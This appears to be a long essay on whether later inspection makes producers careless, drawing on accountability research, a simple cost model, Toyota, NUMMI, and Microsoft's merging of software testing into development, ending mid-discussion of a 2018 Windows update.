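Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and answer for one's own work. If a later check only added accountability, it should make producers more careful, but psychologists have found that accountability often doesn't have that effect. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens people's biases, when it strengthens them, and when it does nothing. The more recent *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016.

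In an interview with Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and are under no pressure to justify something they have already said or done. They then try to think of the objections a reasonable critic might raise. People tend to agree with the audience if they know what it thinks, and if they have to answer for something they can no longer change, they put their effort into defending it.

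Most of this research concerns judgments and opinions, so applying it to shafts requires some care. An operator who knows exactly what the inspector wants will try to produce it. That works if the inspector wants what the drawing specifies, but if the inspector measures only the diameter, the operator may neglect the surface finish. Timing should matter for shafts much as it does for opinions. An operator who knows about the check before he starts can take more care, while one who must explain a tray he has already finished has a motive to blame the steel or the gauge.

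The operator also has to accept the inspector's right to judge him. The 1999 review, as quoted by Beck, warns that people who think an audience is illegitimate may assert their views more vigorously or respond by "disengaging from the task". If operators resented the central inspection departments as bitterly as Juran's supervisors did, a verdict from those departments may have done less to make them careful than the same verdict from an inspector they knew.

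Greater accountability can also change which mistakes people make without making them better at the job. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* with three equally skilled intelligence analysts who must judge whether countries are building nuclear weapons. When the evidence is ambiguous, an analyst who fears missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms than one who fears accusing an innocent country.

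In Cymek's second experiment, first inspectors whose partner would see their marks found slightly more Es than people working alone, but they also wrongly marked more spots (3.8 each, compared with 1.6). Neither difference was significant. If both are real, the first inspectors may have found more Es partly because they were more willing to mark doubtful spots. Similarly, a machinist whose work will be inspected could scrap good shafts to be safe.

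### A producer's choice in numbers

These results conflict less than they first seem to, because some of the experiments hid who had made a mistake and others revealed it. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate why the same check might make one producer more careful and another less.

Suppose that a producer chooses how much effort *e* to put into each item, and that *e* units of effort cost him *e*. With no effort, 30% of his items are defective. More effort lowers the defect rate *p*, with diminishing returns:

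*p* = 0.3 × exp(−*e*)

A later check catches a share *d* of the defects. Each one it catches costs the producer *r*, which might be lost pay, time spent on repairs or embarrassment in front of a colleague. Each escape costs him *L*, perhaps because the customer complains and the company traces the item to him. Both are costs to the producer, which can be very different from the cost to the company. His expected cost per item is

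*e* + *p* × [*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)·*L*]

The bracket is what an average defect costs him. A very small increase in effort lowers the defect rate by *p* times that increase, so it pays him to try harder as long as *p* times the bracket is more than 1. He stops when the two are equal:

*p* = 1 / [*d*·*r* + (1 − *d*)·*L*]

This holds as long as an average defect costs him more than about 3.3. Below that, effort isn't worth his while, and 30% of his items are defective.

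| Cost to him of an escape (*L*) | Cost to him of a caught defect (*r*) | Share caught (*d*) | Defects made | Escapes | Escapes if his care had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 5 | 80% | 4.2% | 0.83% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 80% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 20 | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20 | 80% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 4.0% |

Suppose a producer loses 100 when a defect escapes and 5 when a later check catches it. Without the check, 1% of his items are defective. With a check that catches 80% of defects, his defect rate rises to 4.2%. Escaped defects still fall from 1% to 0.83% of items, but they would have fallen to 0.2% if he had stayed as careful as before.

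Out of 1,000 items, the inspectors would catch about 33 defects, but the number reaching customers would fall only from 10 to about 8. Most of the defects they caught would not have existed without inspection, so the number caught overstates how many customers were spared.

If the producer loses nothing when the check catches a defect, the check does not reduce escapes. He makes 5% of his items defective and the check catches four-fifths of them, so 1% escape, the same as before the check was added. The company now pays for inspection and repairs without any benefit. In this version, escapes stay at 1% until the check catches about 97% of defects. By then the producer has stopped making any effort, so further improvements in the check do reduce escapes.

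A later check makes the producer more careful when the penalty for a caught defect is larger than the penalty for one that escapes. Suppose the penalty is only 5 for an escape, perhaps because nobody can trace it to him, and 20 for a caught defect. The check then reduces the share of his items that are defective from 20% to 5.9%. Only 1.2% of items are defective and escape the check, compared with 4% if he had kept making 20% defective.

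The bracket in the formula is a weighted average of the producer's cost when a defect is caught, *r*, and his cost when it escapes, *L*. A better check shifts the weight from *L* to *r*, so checking makes him less careful if *r* is smaller than *L* and more careful if it is larger.

Checking helps with Taylor's pieceworker, because a bad shaft costs him nothing unless it is rejected. Cymek's first inspectors may have been in a similar position. When they worked alone, nobody they knew would learn that they had missed an E, but a partner who could see their marks might notice.

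With *L* and *r* fixed, a better check never increases escapes, even if it makes the producer more careless. But introducing a check may change *L*. If managers question only the chief inspector when a bad item gets out, the producer no longer bears the full loss. Suppose his loss per escape falls from 100 to 20 when the company sets up its inspection department, while he still loses 5 for each caught defect. Then 12.5% of his items are defective and 2.5% escape, compared with the 1% that escaped without inspection.

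A smaller shift in blame could also do harm. In this example, escapes rise above their original level once the producer's cost per escape drops below 80. An inspection department that catches four-fifths of all defects could therefore leave customers worse off if it relieves producers of more than a fifth of the blame for escapes. No experiment here tests this directly, which would require changing whom the company blames for an escape while leaving the check as it was.

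### What the model leaves out

Taken literally, the model implies that people will make no effort if defects have no consequences for them. Bertović's participants were anonymous, so they had little to lose whether a flaw was caught or missed, yet they found nearly all the flaws. Some people like doing a job properly, or do what they agreed to do.

Pride can enter the model as a penalty that the producer feels for every defect, whoever finds it. If that penalty is 100, the producer in the first example makes 0.5% of his items defective without a check and 0.8% with one. Escapes fall to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% they would reach if his care had not changed, so the loss from his reduced care is now small. This may partly explain why the laboratory experiments find so little slackening among people who go first. Their results may therefore not carry over to workers who have stopped caring about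 the product.

The model also leaves out what a producer learns from being caught. An inspector who explains a fault can help an operator get more from the same effort. If effort becomes twice as productive, the defect rate with the check halves from 4.2% to 2.1%, which is still double the rate without a check. Effort would have to become more than four times as productive to make up for the lost care. That might happen with a new operator, who may be making the same mistake on every shaft without knowing it, but a skilled operator has less to learn.

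The model also leaves out Deming's common causes, which no amount of effort by the producer would remove. If unsuitable steel spoils 4% of items regardless, the defect rate in the first example rises from roughly 5% to 8%, rather than from 1% to 4%. Raising *r* would then punish the producer for defects caused by management as well as his own.

According to the formula, the obvious way to make a producer more careful is to increase the penalty for being caught, but the effect in practice depends on the kind of penalty. Embarrassment in front of a respected colleague and a deduction from wages could have the same *r* and quite different effects. *The social context of accountability* separates these two kinds of consequence in an experiment. Participants rate employees' performance, expecting a supervisor to review the ratings. Some are led to expect feedback on how they justify their ratings,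 and others to expect a reward.

High stakes also give people a reason to hide defects. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if their division's earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, both of which cost the company money. A machinist who loses a day's pay for each rejected shaft may measure more carefully or put doubtful ones in someone else's tray.

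## How did Japanese factories return inspection to production, and what did it achieve?

After Toyota launched the Crown, its first full-scale passenger car, in 1955, its workforce doubled and its output rose sevenfold. Quality improved more slowly. Eiji Toyoda, who later became the company's president, attributed this to a lack of training among the many new workers, inexperienced managers and poor communication between departments. In November 1960 he asked employees to help by "making products so well that testing will not be necessary" (Weber, 2013, *Remembering a Lean Giant*).

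Seven months later the company adopted total quality control, which made every department responsible for quality. Toyota's *Introduction of TQC* lists several first steps, including a campaign to halve defects and study sessions where supervisors worked on problems in their own shops. Elsewhere in its company history, Toyota admits that people still believed for a while that thorough inspection would improve quality, before they began to think in terms of "building quality into the process".

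### From a loose bolt to its cause

A worker on a car assembly line might have about a minute to bolt the driver's seat into each car. Toyota's methods are meant to deal with a loose bolt long before final inspection.

A worker on a Toyota line checks the bolts himself before the car leaves his station. Toyota's *Jidoka*, a guide to part of its production system, calls such people "self-inspecting workers". To inspect his own work, he has to know the standard. Shook (2010), in *How to Change a Culture*, explains that each worker on a Toyota line knows exactly what his job is and is trained to recognise when something has gone wrong. Self-inspection therefore restores two parts of ownership, knowing the standard and being able to check against it.

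In a successive check, each worker inspects the previous worker's job before starting their own. The worker who fits the seat belt, for example, first looks at the seat bolts. Quartzdyne's *Improving Quality*, a manufacturer's description of its own practice, requires that someone who did not do the work check every item, and that the operator responsible for a defect be told immediately and correct the cause. If the wrench of the worker who fits the seats has slipped out of adjustment, every seat he fits will be loose. The worker beside him will tell him after one or two cars, whereas an inspector four hours down the line would tell him after 240. He is also accountable for the loose seats, because nobody else could have fitted them.

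A successive check is still a later check, so this line has more later checks than one with a single inspector at the end. But like the second inspectors in the simulated chemical plant, the seat-belt worker may stop looking if she has not found a loose bolt for months.

Poka-yoke, Japanese for mistake-proofing, means adding something to the job that prevents an error or reveals it at once, without relying on a person who may get bored. In an example from Toyota, a device connected to a worker's electric screwdriver checks for loose screws and lights a red lamp if it finds one. Other devices make the error impossible. *A Brief Tutorial*, an online guide, describes a machine that stays idle unless a nut is in place. In *Zero Quality Control Source Inspection and the Poka-Yoke System*, the engineer Shingo collected 112 examples, most of which cost less than $100.

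Poka-yoke gives the worker a better way to check his work, but it also makes his care less important. He may look less closely at the bolts once he trusts the lamp. That does little harm if the lamp almost never fails, but the lamp will not help him notice a tear in the seat.

Under Toyota's principle of jidoka, a machine or a worker stops production when something is wrong. The company traces the principle to a loom that its founder's father, Sakichi Toyoda, designed to stop by itself when a thread broke. On the car line, a worker who cannot fix a problem in time presses a call button or pulls a cord, and an electric board called an andon shows the team leader that he needs help.

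Toyota hired Shook in 1983 to help prepare American workers for NUMMI, its joint venture with General Motors (GM) in Fremont, California. When GM managers asked whether Toyota really meant to give those workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied, "No, we intend to give them the obligation to stop it". In practice, the worker shares that power with the team leader, who comes over within the minute or so that the job takes, while the line keeps moving towards a fixed point. The line stops there only if the leader decides to let it.

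In 1995, at an American carmaker's plant near Detroit that lacked this arrangement, Shook saw a worker fit the wrong part. The worker realised it at once, but the car had already moved on. The nearest button was about 30 paces away, and pressing it would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor whose "help" he probably would not have liked. He did nothing, and nobody else except Shook ever knew. He knew the standard and had noticed his own error, so being more conscientious would hardly have helped. He needed the authority to stop or correct the work, and a way to report a mistake without being punished.

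Once the team has dealt with the loose bolt, it looks for the cause by asking "why?" until it reaches something worth changing. The bolt was loose because it jammed, it jammed because there was paint in the thread, and the paint got in because a protective plug had fallen out. The seat worker cannot redesign the plug. Deming thought most defects had causes like this, which only management could remove, and the line stop lets the worker bring them to management's attention.

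GM employees who trained in Japan told Shook that at home they were used to the "five whos" instead of the "five whys". Toyota's trainers still called people out "loud and clear" if they repeated the same mistake. A worker therefore lost little by admitting a first error.

### What did the inspectors still do?

Shingo objected to a particular use of inspection. *A Brief Tutorial* describes his three types. Judgment inspection sorts good products from bad, so an inspector would find the loose seat at the end of the line and send the car for repair. Informative inspection uses the same finding to correct the process, in this case by resetting the wrench. Source inspection checks the conditions that produce defects, so someone would test the wrench before the shift began.

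An inspection department can help improve quality as well as judge it, provided its findings get back to production. Toyota planned such a department long before total quality control. Toyota's *Efforts for Quality Control* describes how Kiichiro Toyoda, the company's executive vice president, put himself in charge of inspection and improvement after Toyota built its Koromo plant in 1938. His staff were to examine defects from the field in front of the people responsible at each plant, and then set new work methods. They were also to display defective parts while those people looked for the causes, and collect defect figures every month to see whether the remedies worked.

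Kiichiro also wanted the inspectors to report directly to the plant administration. He saw no conflict between independent inspection and making production find the causes of its own defects. The plan was never properly tried because wartime policy put quantity first.

Eiji Toyoda's hope that testing would become unnecessary has not come true either. Toyota's certified inspectors, whom the company calls the "last line of defense", check each finished car at 1,500 points, including installed parts, scratches, lights and oil leaks. They would be worth keeping even if the factory got each point right 99.99% of the time, because about 14% of cars would still reach them with at least one fault, assuming errors were independent.

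Toyota also turned to inspection during a recall in 1969. According to its *Response to Recall Problems*, the company issued safety instructions that included strict inspections, then carried out comprehensive inspections with its suppliers. It later marked the drawings of all safety-related parts so that engineers would give special priority to the quality of those parts.

Toyota added checks at the source and kept the later inspections. Because independent inspectors remained, Toyota's success cannot show that they make workers careless.

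In the mid-1960s, after the company had won the Deming Prize, Japan's award for quality management, Shoichiro Toyoda credited the total quality control campaign he had led with better products, a larger share of the Japanese market and lower costs. He gave no figure for the improvement in quality.

### Air conditioners in two countries

In 1981 and 1982 David Garvin of Harvard Business School visited almost every American factory that made room air conditioners, and also factories in Japan. According to Flower (1990), who later interviewed him, Garvin gave out hundreds of questionnaires and questioned everyone from line supervisors to chief executives. Air conditioners suited the comparison because both countries made them, and Garvin found that the assembly lines had similar layouts.

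The Christian Science Monitor reported his main results in August 1983, in *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market*. The median American manufacturer had 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, and the median Japanese manufacturer had less than one. In the first year of warranty, the Japanese rate of service calls was almost 17 times better than the American average.

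The assembly figure is closer to first-pass yield than the other figure, though one unit can have several defects. If defects were distributed randomly across units, about 53% of the American air conditioners and more than 99% of the Japanese ones would have gone through assembly without a defect.

American factories made at least 63 times as many assembly defects as Japanese ones but had only about 17 times as many service calls. If service calls came only from assembly defects, an American defect would have been about a quarter as likely as a Japanese one to reach a customer, perhaps because American plants did more sorting and repair before shipping. The comparison suggests this but doesn't prove it, because customers also call about faulty designs and bad installation, and the assembly figures are medians while the American service figure is an average.

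American manufacturers disputed the figures. Irwin Hersh, a vice president at Emerson Quiet Kool, told The Christian Science Monitor that companies defined defects differently and that his company counted paint dots and crooked labels. This could explain some of the gap, but to explain all of it, more than 98% of the American defects would have to be things that Japanese plants did not count. It would not explain the service calls either, since few people request a repair over a crooked label. Hersh also said that Emerson had cut its defects from 70 per 100 units to about 50 in a couple of years, which was still far above the Japanese median.

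Garvin attributed the difference to the Japanese being better at "doing the little things right". Their managers reviewed defect data every day, while those at the best American company did so ten times a month. Reports from Japanese repair staff were detailed and reached the factory in a week to a month, while American reports were vague and took a month to a year. If a report took a year, the factory might already have built another season's units with the same fault.

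At most of the Japanese plants, assembly-line supervisors thought that quality mattered most to the company, so a worker who stopped to fix a bad joint would please them. Most American supervisors ranked the production schedule first and would be annoyed by the delay. Juran remembered the same schedule pressure from Hawthorne in the 1920s.

Flower reports that Garvin also found that exhaustive testing did not guarantee high quality. The length of production runs made a big difference, as did the way a factory handled layoffs and seniority. When a plant lays off its newest people, those who stay may have to take over unfamiliar jobs and make beginners' mistakes, however much they care. Garvin told Flower that when something went wrong on an assembly line, the worker more often than not lacked the right tools, parts or instructions.

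Plants with many defects have more reason to test, so heavy testing and poor quality could go together even if testing improved the products. His finding about testing therefore does not mean that testing caused defects. The study compared whole companies, which differed in many ways, including their suppliers and employment policies. It found an enormous difference in quality at the point of production, and it suggests that separate inspectors explain only a small part of that difference.

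### Sharp in Memphis

A popular explanation at the time was that Japanese workers were simply more diligent. Two factories that placed American workers under Japanese management provided a rough test of that idea.

The American electronics company RCA built a television factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 1966 and closed it five years later. The plant had unauthorised strikes, apparent sabotage and layoffs that cut the workforce from 4,200 to 1,600. At times hundreds of defective sets clogged the aisles, and technicians had trouble reaching them for repairs. Sharp opened a factory in the city in the late 1970s. *Factory Magic* (Calonius, 1983) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Sharp's factory made a million televisions and a million microwave ovens in four years.

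All of the assembly workers at the Sharp plant were American, as were 85% of the managers, and they used the same equipment as American competitors. American suppliers provided 70% of the television parts. The plant reached 90% of the productivity of Sharp's factories in Japan, and consumer groups rated its products highly. Calonius describes the defect level only as low, so his article doesn't show how much better the plant was than RCA's.

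Some of the methods gave workers more control over quality. A data sheet travelled with each microwave oven, and managers used the results to trace problems on the line. Small groups of workers, called quality circles, met on company time to solve problems they had chosen. Randy Howle, an assembly worker, was close enough to the job to see that people had trouble lining up a bracket with five screw holes. He made a poka-yoke device, a metal dowel that fitted into the middle hole and held the bracket in place while they put in the other four screws.

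Sharp also inspected its suppliers' parts strictly. It measured the first piece in every shipment of Jeff Talbot's wire oven racks and rejected the lot if that piece was not exactly right. Talbot said other companies would have used parts that were slightly out of tolerance. Sharp gave its suppliers letter grades, and of the 61 that Calonius lists, 31 were As and three were Ds. Talbot, who had a C, hoped to cut the reject rate in his own factory from a high of 12% to 1% or 2%, and to send Sharp less than 1% defective parts.

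For Talbot, then, strict inspection later was a reason to take more care during production, because he could lose a whole shipment over one bad piece. Sharp also showed suppliers how to improve. It helped the plastics company Bryan with training and hourly audits of its assembly line, so that Bryan could find problems sooner. Sharp's eventual goal was parts so good that it would not need to inspect them, but even a Japanese supplier with a perfect rating said this was very hard to achieve.

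The comparison with RCA is loose. Sharp's plant opened about eight years after RCA's closed, so the two companies probably employed mostly different people. Sharp had also avoided layoffs through a recession, while RCA had dismissed more than half of its workforce. There was still tension at Sharp's plant. In 1980 federal labour officials accused the company of interrogating and threatening employees over a union, and it later agreed to post notices promising not to harass them. Sharp's quality control manager said that he had never worked so hard.

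### NUMMI in Fremont

NUMMI is the better test because it employed many of the same workers as GM's old Fremont plant, which had one of the company's worst records for quality and productivity. When the plant closed in 1982, it had more than 700 unresolved grievances, and about a quarter of its workers were absent on a typical day. NUMMI began making cars there in late 1984, and Adler (1992), in *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'*, found that 85% of the workers it hired had worked for GM in Fremont. The same union represented them.

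Within two years, consumers and GM's auditors ranked NUMMI's main car, the Chevrolet Nova, in the highest quality category among domestic and foreign cars. The plant had also become the most productive car assembly plant in the United States. Absenteeism averaged 2.5%, and workers filed only about 30 grievances in the first four years.

Better machines explain little of this. *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing* notes that NUMMI used the same buildings, apart from a new stamping plant, and its technology was not very different.

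Shook writes that NUMMI achieved this with "the exact same workers", which is a slight overstatement. The closure had put 5,000 people out of work. Shook describes NUMMI's workforce as a couple of thousand, so if 85% of them came from the old plant, NUMMI rehired about a third of those who had lost their jobs. In an article for the Lean Enterprise Institute, he denies that the hiring process weeded out the old troublemakers, but people who had found other work or moved away would have been less likely to apply. Those who returned had also seen the plant close once, which gave them a strong reason to keep it open.

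NUMMI kept Taylor's close study of work but gave much of the planning back to the shop floor. It prescribed each movement in more detail than GM had, and expected workers to follow the standard to the second. The old plant had employed 82 industrial engineers to define methods. NUMMI employed none for that purpose and had teams of workers write the standards, agree them with the other shift and neighbouring teams, and keep revising them. Over 70% of workers took part in the suggestion scheme each year.

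Adler interviewed managers, supporters and union dissidents. They all agreed that people worked harder than they had under GM, and nobody disputed that they preferred NUMMI. However, he did fairly few interviews and warned that one case can neither prove nor disprove a theory.

Workers at NUMMI had ownership of quality within a standard way of working. A worker had to tighten the seat bolts in a set order, but he could help choose that order, see when it failed and call someone who had to respond. He also had some protection if an improvement made his job unnecessary. When sales fell in the late 1980s and the plant had several hundred more workers than it needed, the company committed in its contract to take steps such as cutting operating hours and managers' bonuses before laying anyone off. Without a promise like that, a worker who suggests a quicker method may lose his job because of it.

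### Too many changes at once

NUMMI makes it hard to argue that Fremont's cars were bad because its workers were bad, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from making those workers responsible for inspection. The managers, training, suppliers and job security also changed, and so did the car. The workers were now building a renamed Toyota Corolla, which Toyota already made at the Japanese plant on which it had modelled NUMMI. A design whose parts go together easily will have fewer defects regardless of who assembles or checks it.

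Sharp's changes were almost as sweeping and included tougher inspection of parts. Toyota's changes in 1961 combined clearer targets from top management with training and closer cooperation between departments. Separating the effects of such changes may not make sense. *Managing for Quality in the US and in Japan*, a survey of the literature, presents the Japanese practices as an integrated approach whose parts depend on one another. For example, an andon cord is not much use if no team leader comes when it is pulled, and a worker who fears for his job may not pull it.

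Some improvements did not depend on machine operators inspecting anything. In *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan*, Deming describes "spectacular" results within a year of the statistics courses that engineers and managers began attending in 1950. One steel company used 28% less coal per ton of steel, and a cable company greatly reduced its rework. Deming had taught some of those courses, so he was not a neutral judge, but if he was right, Japanese industry made large gains simply by measuring its processes properly.

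A firm's methods seem to have mattered more than its nationality. *An Empirical Study of American and Japanese Approaches to Quality Management* (1988) draws on visits to ten transportation and electrical firms in the United States. Managers at the Japanese firms appeared committed to quality as a way to raise market share, profit and productivity, as did managers at American firms that had broken with traditional practice.

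The most useful comparison for the argument about ownership is McGown's (2010) *The Effectiveness of Quality Control Systems in Australia and Japan*. It used extensive interviews to study five cases, including Japanese companies at home, Japanese subsidiaries in Australia and an Australian carmaker. The Japanese approach relied on formal procedures, data and engineers. Australian practice concentrated on people, labour relations and cultural change, and its procedures, data and engineering were generally inadequate.

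McGown concluded that starting with the social side, as the Australian approach did, was unlikely to produce an effective quality system. She found some evidence that solving technical problems in production also improved people's experience of work. Shook drew a similar lesson from NUMMI, where attitudes changed after managers had changed what people did all day. These findings suggest that the main problem in factories was not that workers no longer felt responsible for quality. The worker in Detroit already knew that he had fitted the wrong part, but the button was 30 paces away, and a campaign to make him care about quality would not have changed that.

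## What happened when software companies gave testing back to developers?

Copies of a program are almost perfect, so a fault in the original reaches every customer. Testers look for faults before release by running the program in many different ways and comparing what it does with what it should do. In the late 2000s Microsoft had about 9,000 testers, as many as it had developers, according to *How We Test Software at Microsoft* (Page, Johnston and Rollison, 2009).

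Many of them were "software development engineers in test" (SDETs), programmers who wrote automated tests for other people's code. These tests are short programs that run the product and check the result. In *How Big Tech does Quality Assurance (QA)*, Orosz (2023) draws on his years as a Microsoft developer and on interviews with engineers at several large companies. He puts the usual ratio at two developers to one SDET until about 2014, so the book's equal numbers may not have applied to every team.

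SDETs had their own managers and career path, like inspectors in a separate department, but they often worked much closer to production. Page and colleagues describe "feature crews" of three to five developers, three to five testers and a program manager, who built one feature together. The Office 2007 project had more than 3,000 of these crews. A crew could add its feature to the main product only after meeting conditions such as closing every known bug and having tests that exercised 80% of the new code.

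### One change under two systems

Suppose a developer is adding a date search to a messaging service. The user enters two dates and gets a list of the messages sent between them. The developer's first version crashes if the user enters the later date first.

On Orosz's old team at Skype, she would have finished the code, updated a ticket and started on something else. A tester would have picked up the ticket a day or two later, found the crash and reopened the ticket. She would have gone back to code she had half forgotten, fixed it and returned it a few days later. The tester might then have found another bug. Orosz calls this "ticket ping-pong" and says it happened more often than he would like to admit.

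The change would also have gone through the automated tests. Brian Harry, who ran Visual Studio Team Services (VSTS), Microsoft's online tools for programmers, describes his group's old tests in *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). The group had tens of thousands, many of which operated the product's screens as a user would. A full run took most of a day. People then spent many more hours working out which failures were real, and days or weeks repairing tests that a legitimate change had broken.

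Harry's group began replacing this system in about 2015. Under the new one, the developer writes the tests for her own search. The quickest tests run automatically when she asks to add her code to the shared product. If one of them triggers the crash by entering the dates in the wrong order, she finds out while the code is still fresh in her mind. Slower tests run throughout the day on a full copy of the service. The group then releases the change to one ring of users at a time and can switch the feature off.

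### Why Microsoft merged the jobs

Faster releases alone might have forced the change. Visual Studio Magazine's *What Makes Microsoft Run* (2015) reported from one of Harry's talks that his teams had gone from releasing every nine months to every three weeks by 2015. However careful its developers are, a company can't wait weeks for test repairs in a three-week cycle, as it could in a nine-month one.

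Harry also complained of a "lack of accountability on the developers", who had little motivation to write code that was easy to test. A test can check the date logic almost instantly if the developer of the date search keeps it separate from the screen, but otherwise the test has to open the page, type the dates and wait. Mixing the two may save the developer an hour but take up a week of the tester's time, which she had no particular reason to care about under the old system.

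Orosz gives a more direct example of developers leaving quality to testers. His team for Skype on the Xbox One console had 12 developers and six SDETs, and they argued over who should write unit tests, which check one small piece of code on its own. Several developers wanted the SDETs to do it. Orosz believes the argument would never have arisen without SDETs, and says he has seen it in every team that had them. But the developers who wanted to hand over the tests had come from the games industry, where developers typically don't write automated tests, so they may have brought the habit with them. They lost the argument, so the developers wrote the unit tests and the SDETs did everything else.

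Some developers looked down on SDETs, who knew they would have better careers as developers. Like resentment of factory inspectors, this disdain could have made the testers' verdicts less effective.

However, responsibility had not passed entirely to testers. In 2004 a member of Microsoft's Exchange team, quoted by Orosz, joked that an SDET's "back-side is rarely on the line". Developers had the stressful days before a release. Juran's chief inspector, who had to explain why a defect got out, seems to have been more accountable than an SDET.

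There is little evidence from other companies. In *A Survey on What Developers Think About Testing* (2023), three developers said they were satisfied with how much they tested because another person or department was responsible for testing. Critics of inspection departments worry about this attitude, but three answers cannot show how common it is or whether those developers wrote worse code.

In early 2014 Orosz joined another Skype team, which released a new version every day. The team officially had six developers and three SDETs, but the engineering manager and the test lead had all nine write the product and test their own work, without telling the rest of the company. Microsoft formally retired the SDET role in mid-2014. In July it announced 18,000 layoffs, which eliminated many SDET jobs, so saving money may have been part of the motive for retiring the role.

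Orosz says his team became much more productive and stopped arguing about whether to fix bugs that testers reported. Harry wrote in 2017 that his group was starting to see better quality, faster work and happier engineers, but he published no defect rates, and the merger made a before-and-after comparison harder. On Orosz's first team, the share of tickets that testers never reopened would have been a reasonable measure of first-pass yield, but nobody keeps that record once developers do all the testing before they hand anything over.

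Giving developers the job of testing also took a lot of work. Harry's group threw away tests that had taken eight years to write and spent more than two years replacing them. In some three-week periods, this took up most of a team's time, and after 18 months Harry himself was pressing to know when it would end.

The new tests had to be reliable as well as fast. By 2017 the group was running them about 450 times a day, with roughly 45,300 tests in each run. Even if each test wrongly failed only once in 100,000 attempts, more than a third of the runs would contain a false alarm. Harry warned that developers who lose confidence in tests are tempted to ignore real failures. His group reran its less reliable tests around the clock on code that had already passed, switched off any that failed, and filed a bug for each. It recorded 170 of these bugs over a few release cycles and resolved them in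 3.75 days on average. A few of the bugs turned out to be faults in the product.

### "Test your own code!"

Microsoft's internal IT department had traditionally held that "you should never test your own code", because a second pair of eyes was always better. Around the start of 2015, the Microsoft post *Don't Call My Baby Ugly* reversed the rule: "Let me repeat, test your own code!"

The post tries to answer objections that engineers had raised. One was that developers might not test as well as testers, so more bugs would slip through. The department's answer was to have former testers review the developers' tests, and to release each feature to the immediate team first, then to trial users, then to everyone. It called this staged release "flighting". Engineers also asked how they would know when they had tested enough. The department's answer was again flighting, because data from real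 use would show whether the feature worked. Some bugs would probably reach customers, but the engineers could switch the feature off while they fixed them.

The last objection was that people cannot judge their own work objectively. The department advised engineers to ask themselves what their tester would have found, and to remember that the code belonged to the company, not to them. That may make a developer less defensive about criticism, but she still won't know which of her assumptions is wrong.

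Suppose the developer of the date search assumes that "up to 5 March" excludes the 5th. She writes both the search and its test on that assumption, so the test passes. The search doesn't crash, so data from real use may also look normal even though customers can't find messages sent on the 5th. She could reread her code carefully and still miss the mistake, but a tester new to the feature might try a message from the 5th within minutes.

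Bennett similarly argues in *Developing without a Safety Net* that engineers can write automated checks for the errors they can think of. *Testability First!* (2019), a case study of one software project, found eight pairs of recurring bugs, all of which testers working by hand had caught before release. The project's developers decided what to test mostly by personal opinion, under pressure to add features, so better habits might have caught some of these bugs earlier. But a project that dismissed its testers without improving those habits would presumably have shipped the bugs.

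Testers can also contribute without acting as a final gate. Orosz built features alongside SDETs after the merger and found that they were very good at pointing out unusual cases he had not considered. Neves, Magalhaes and Campos surveyed test engineers in industry for *Elevating Software Quality in Agile Environments* (2024) and concluded that they could strengthen developers' unit tests by helping to design them. A tester who asks "what about messages sent on the 5th?" before the developer writes any code prevents the mistake, and the developer still does her own testing.

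### Google and Yahoo

Google kept its specialists but changed their work. In reply to a reader of *From QA to Engineering Productivity* (2016), Google said that all its engineers must write tests for their own code, and that it actively avoids having test engineers write all the tests for other people's. The company had turned its "software engineers in test" into engineers for "tools and infrastructure", who concentrate on making development and testing faster. In a machine shop, they would make better gauges for the operators rather than measure the operators' shafts. Google still had test engineers, some in product teams and some in groups of their own.

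Yahoo went further and eliminated its test and quality assurance team. Two executives, Amotz Maimon and Jay Rossiter, said this led to fewer errors and much faster development (Perry, 2015, *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net*). Engineers could no longer hand finished code to another team for checking. Their code went live, and any failure affected customers directly. Rossiter told Perry that this "caused a paradigm shift in how engineers thought about problems".

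That sounds like ownership of quality, but the executives also gave an explanation that does not depend on engineers taking more care. They said human checkers introduce errors, so removing them helps even if the automated system sometimes fails. Perry also reports that the change required some "tough parenting". Both men were judging a change their own company had made, and "fewer errors" may mean only that people reported fewer. Bennett doubts that removing the team caused the improvement, because Yahoo had automated much more of its checking at the same time.

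Slashdot's *Should Developers Do All Their Own QA?* quotes Oliver Brennan, head of development at the fashion retailer The Iconic, as saying that developers were already testing their own work and that a second layer of testing "just makes people lazy". The company nevertheless put every new feature behind a switch so that developers could quickly turn off a faulty one.

Surveys of many companies can provide broader evidence than a few executives' recollections. The largest is probably DORA, a Google research programme on how software teams perform. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, used survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative data. They focused mainly on AI and found that it magnifies the strengths of organisations that already perform well and the dysfunctions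 of those that struggle. Harvey (2025), summarising the findings in *DORA 2025*, wrote that AI raised the amount of work teams delivered, but often made it less stable. He told TechTarget that the effects were relative, measured in standard deviations, and the improvements were not huge.

These are correlations, and a survey on who should test code would have the same weakness. If teams whose developers write the tests had fewer failures, the reason might be greater care, or it might be that fast tests and well-organised code make it easy both to let developers test and to avoid failures. Comparing teams that need outside approval for their changes with teams that don't would raise the same problem, because managers may demand approval where failures are already common or expensive.

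### Windows without its testers

In October 2018 Microsoft withdrew an update to Windows 10 because it was deleting users' files. Critics blamed the loss of the testers. The Register's *Memo to Microsoft* (2018) linked a crisis in Windows quality to the layoffs of 2014. Jerry Berg, a former senior SDET who spent 15 years at Microsoft, also pointed to the changes in testing, according to gHacks' *Former Microsoft Employee explains why bugs in Windows updates increased*.

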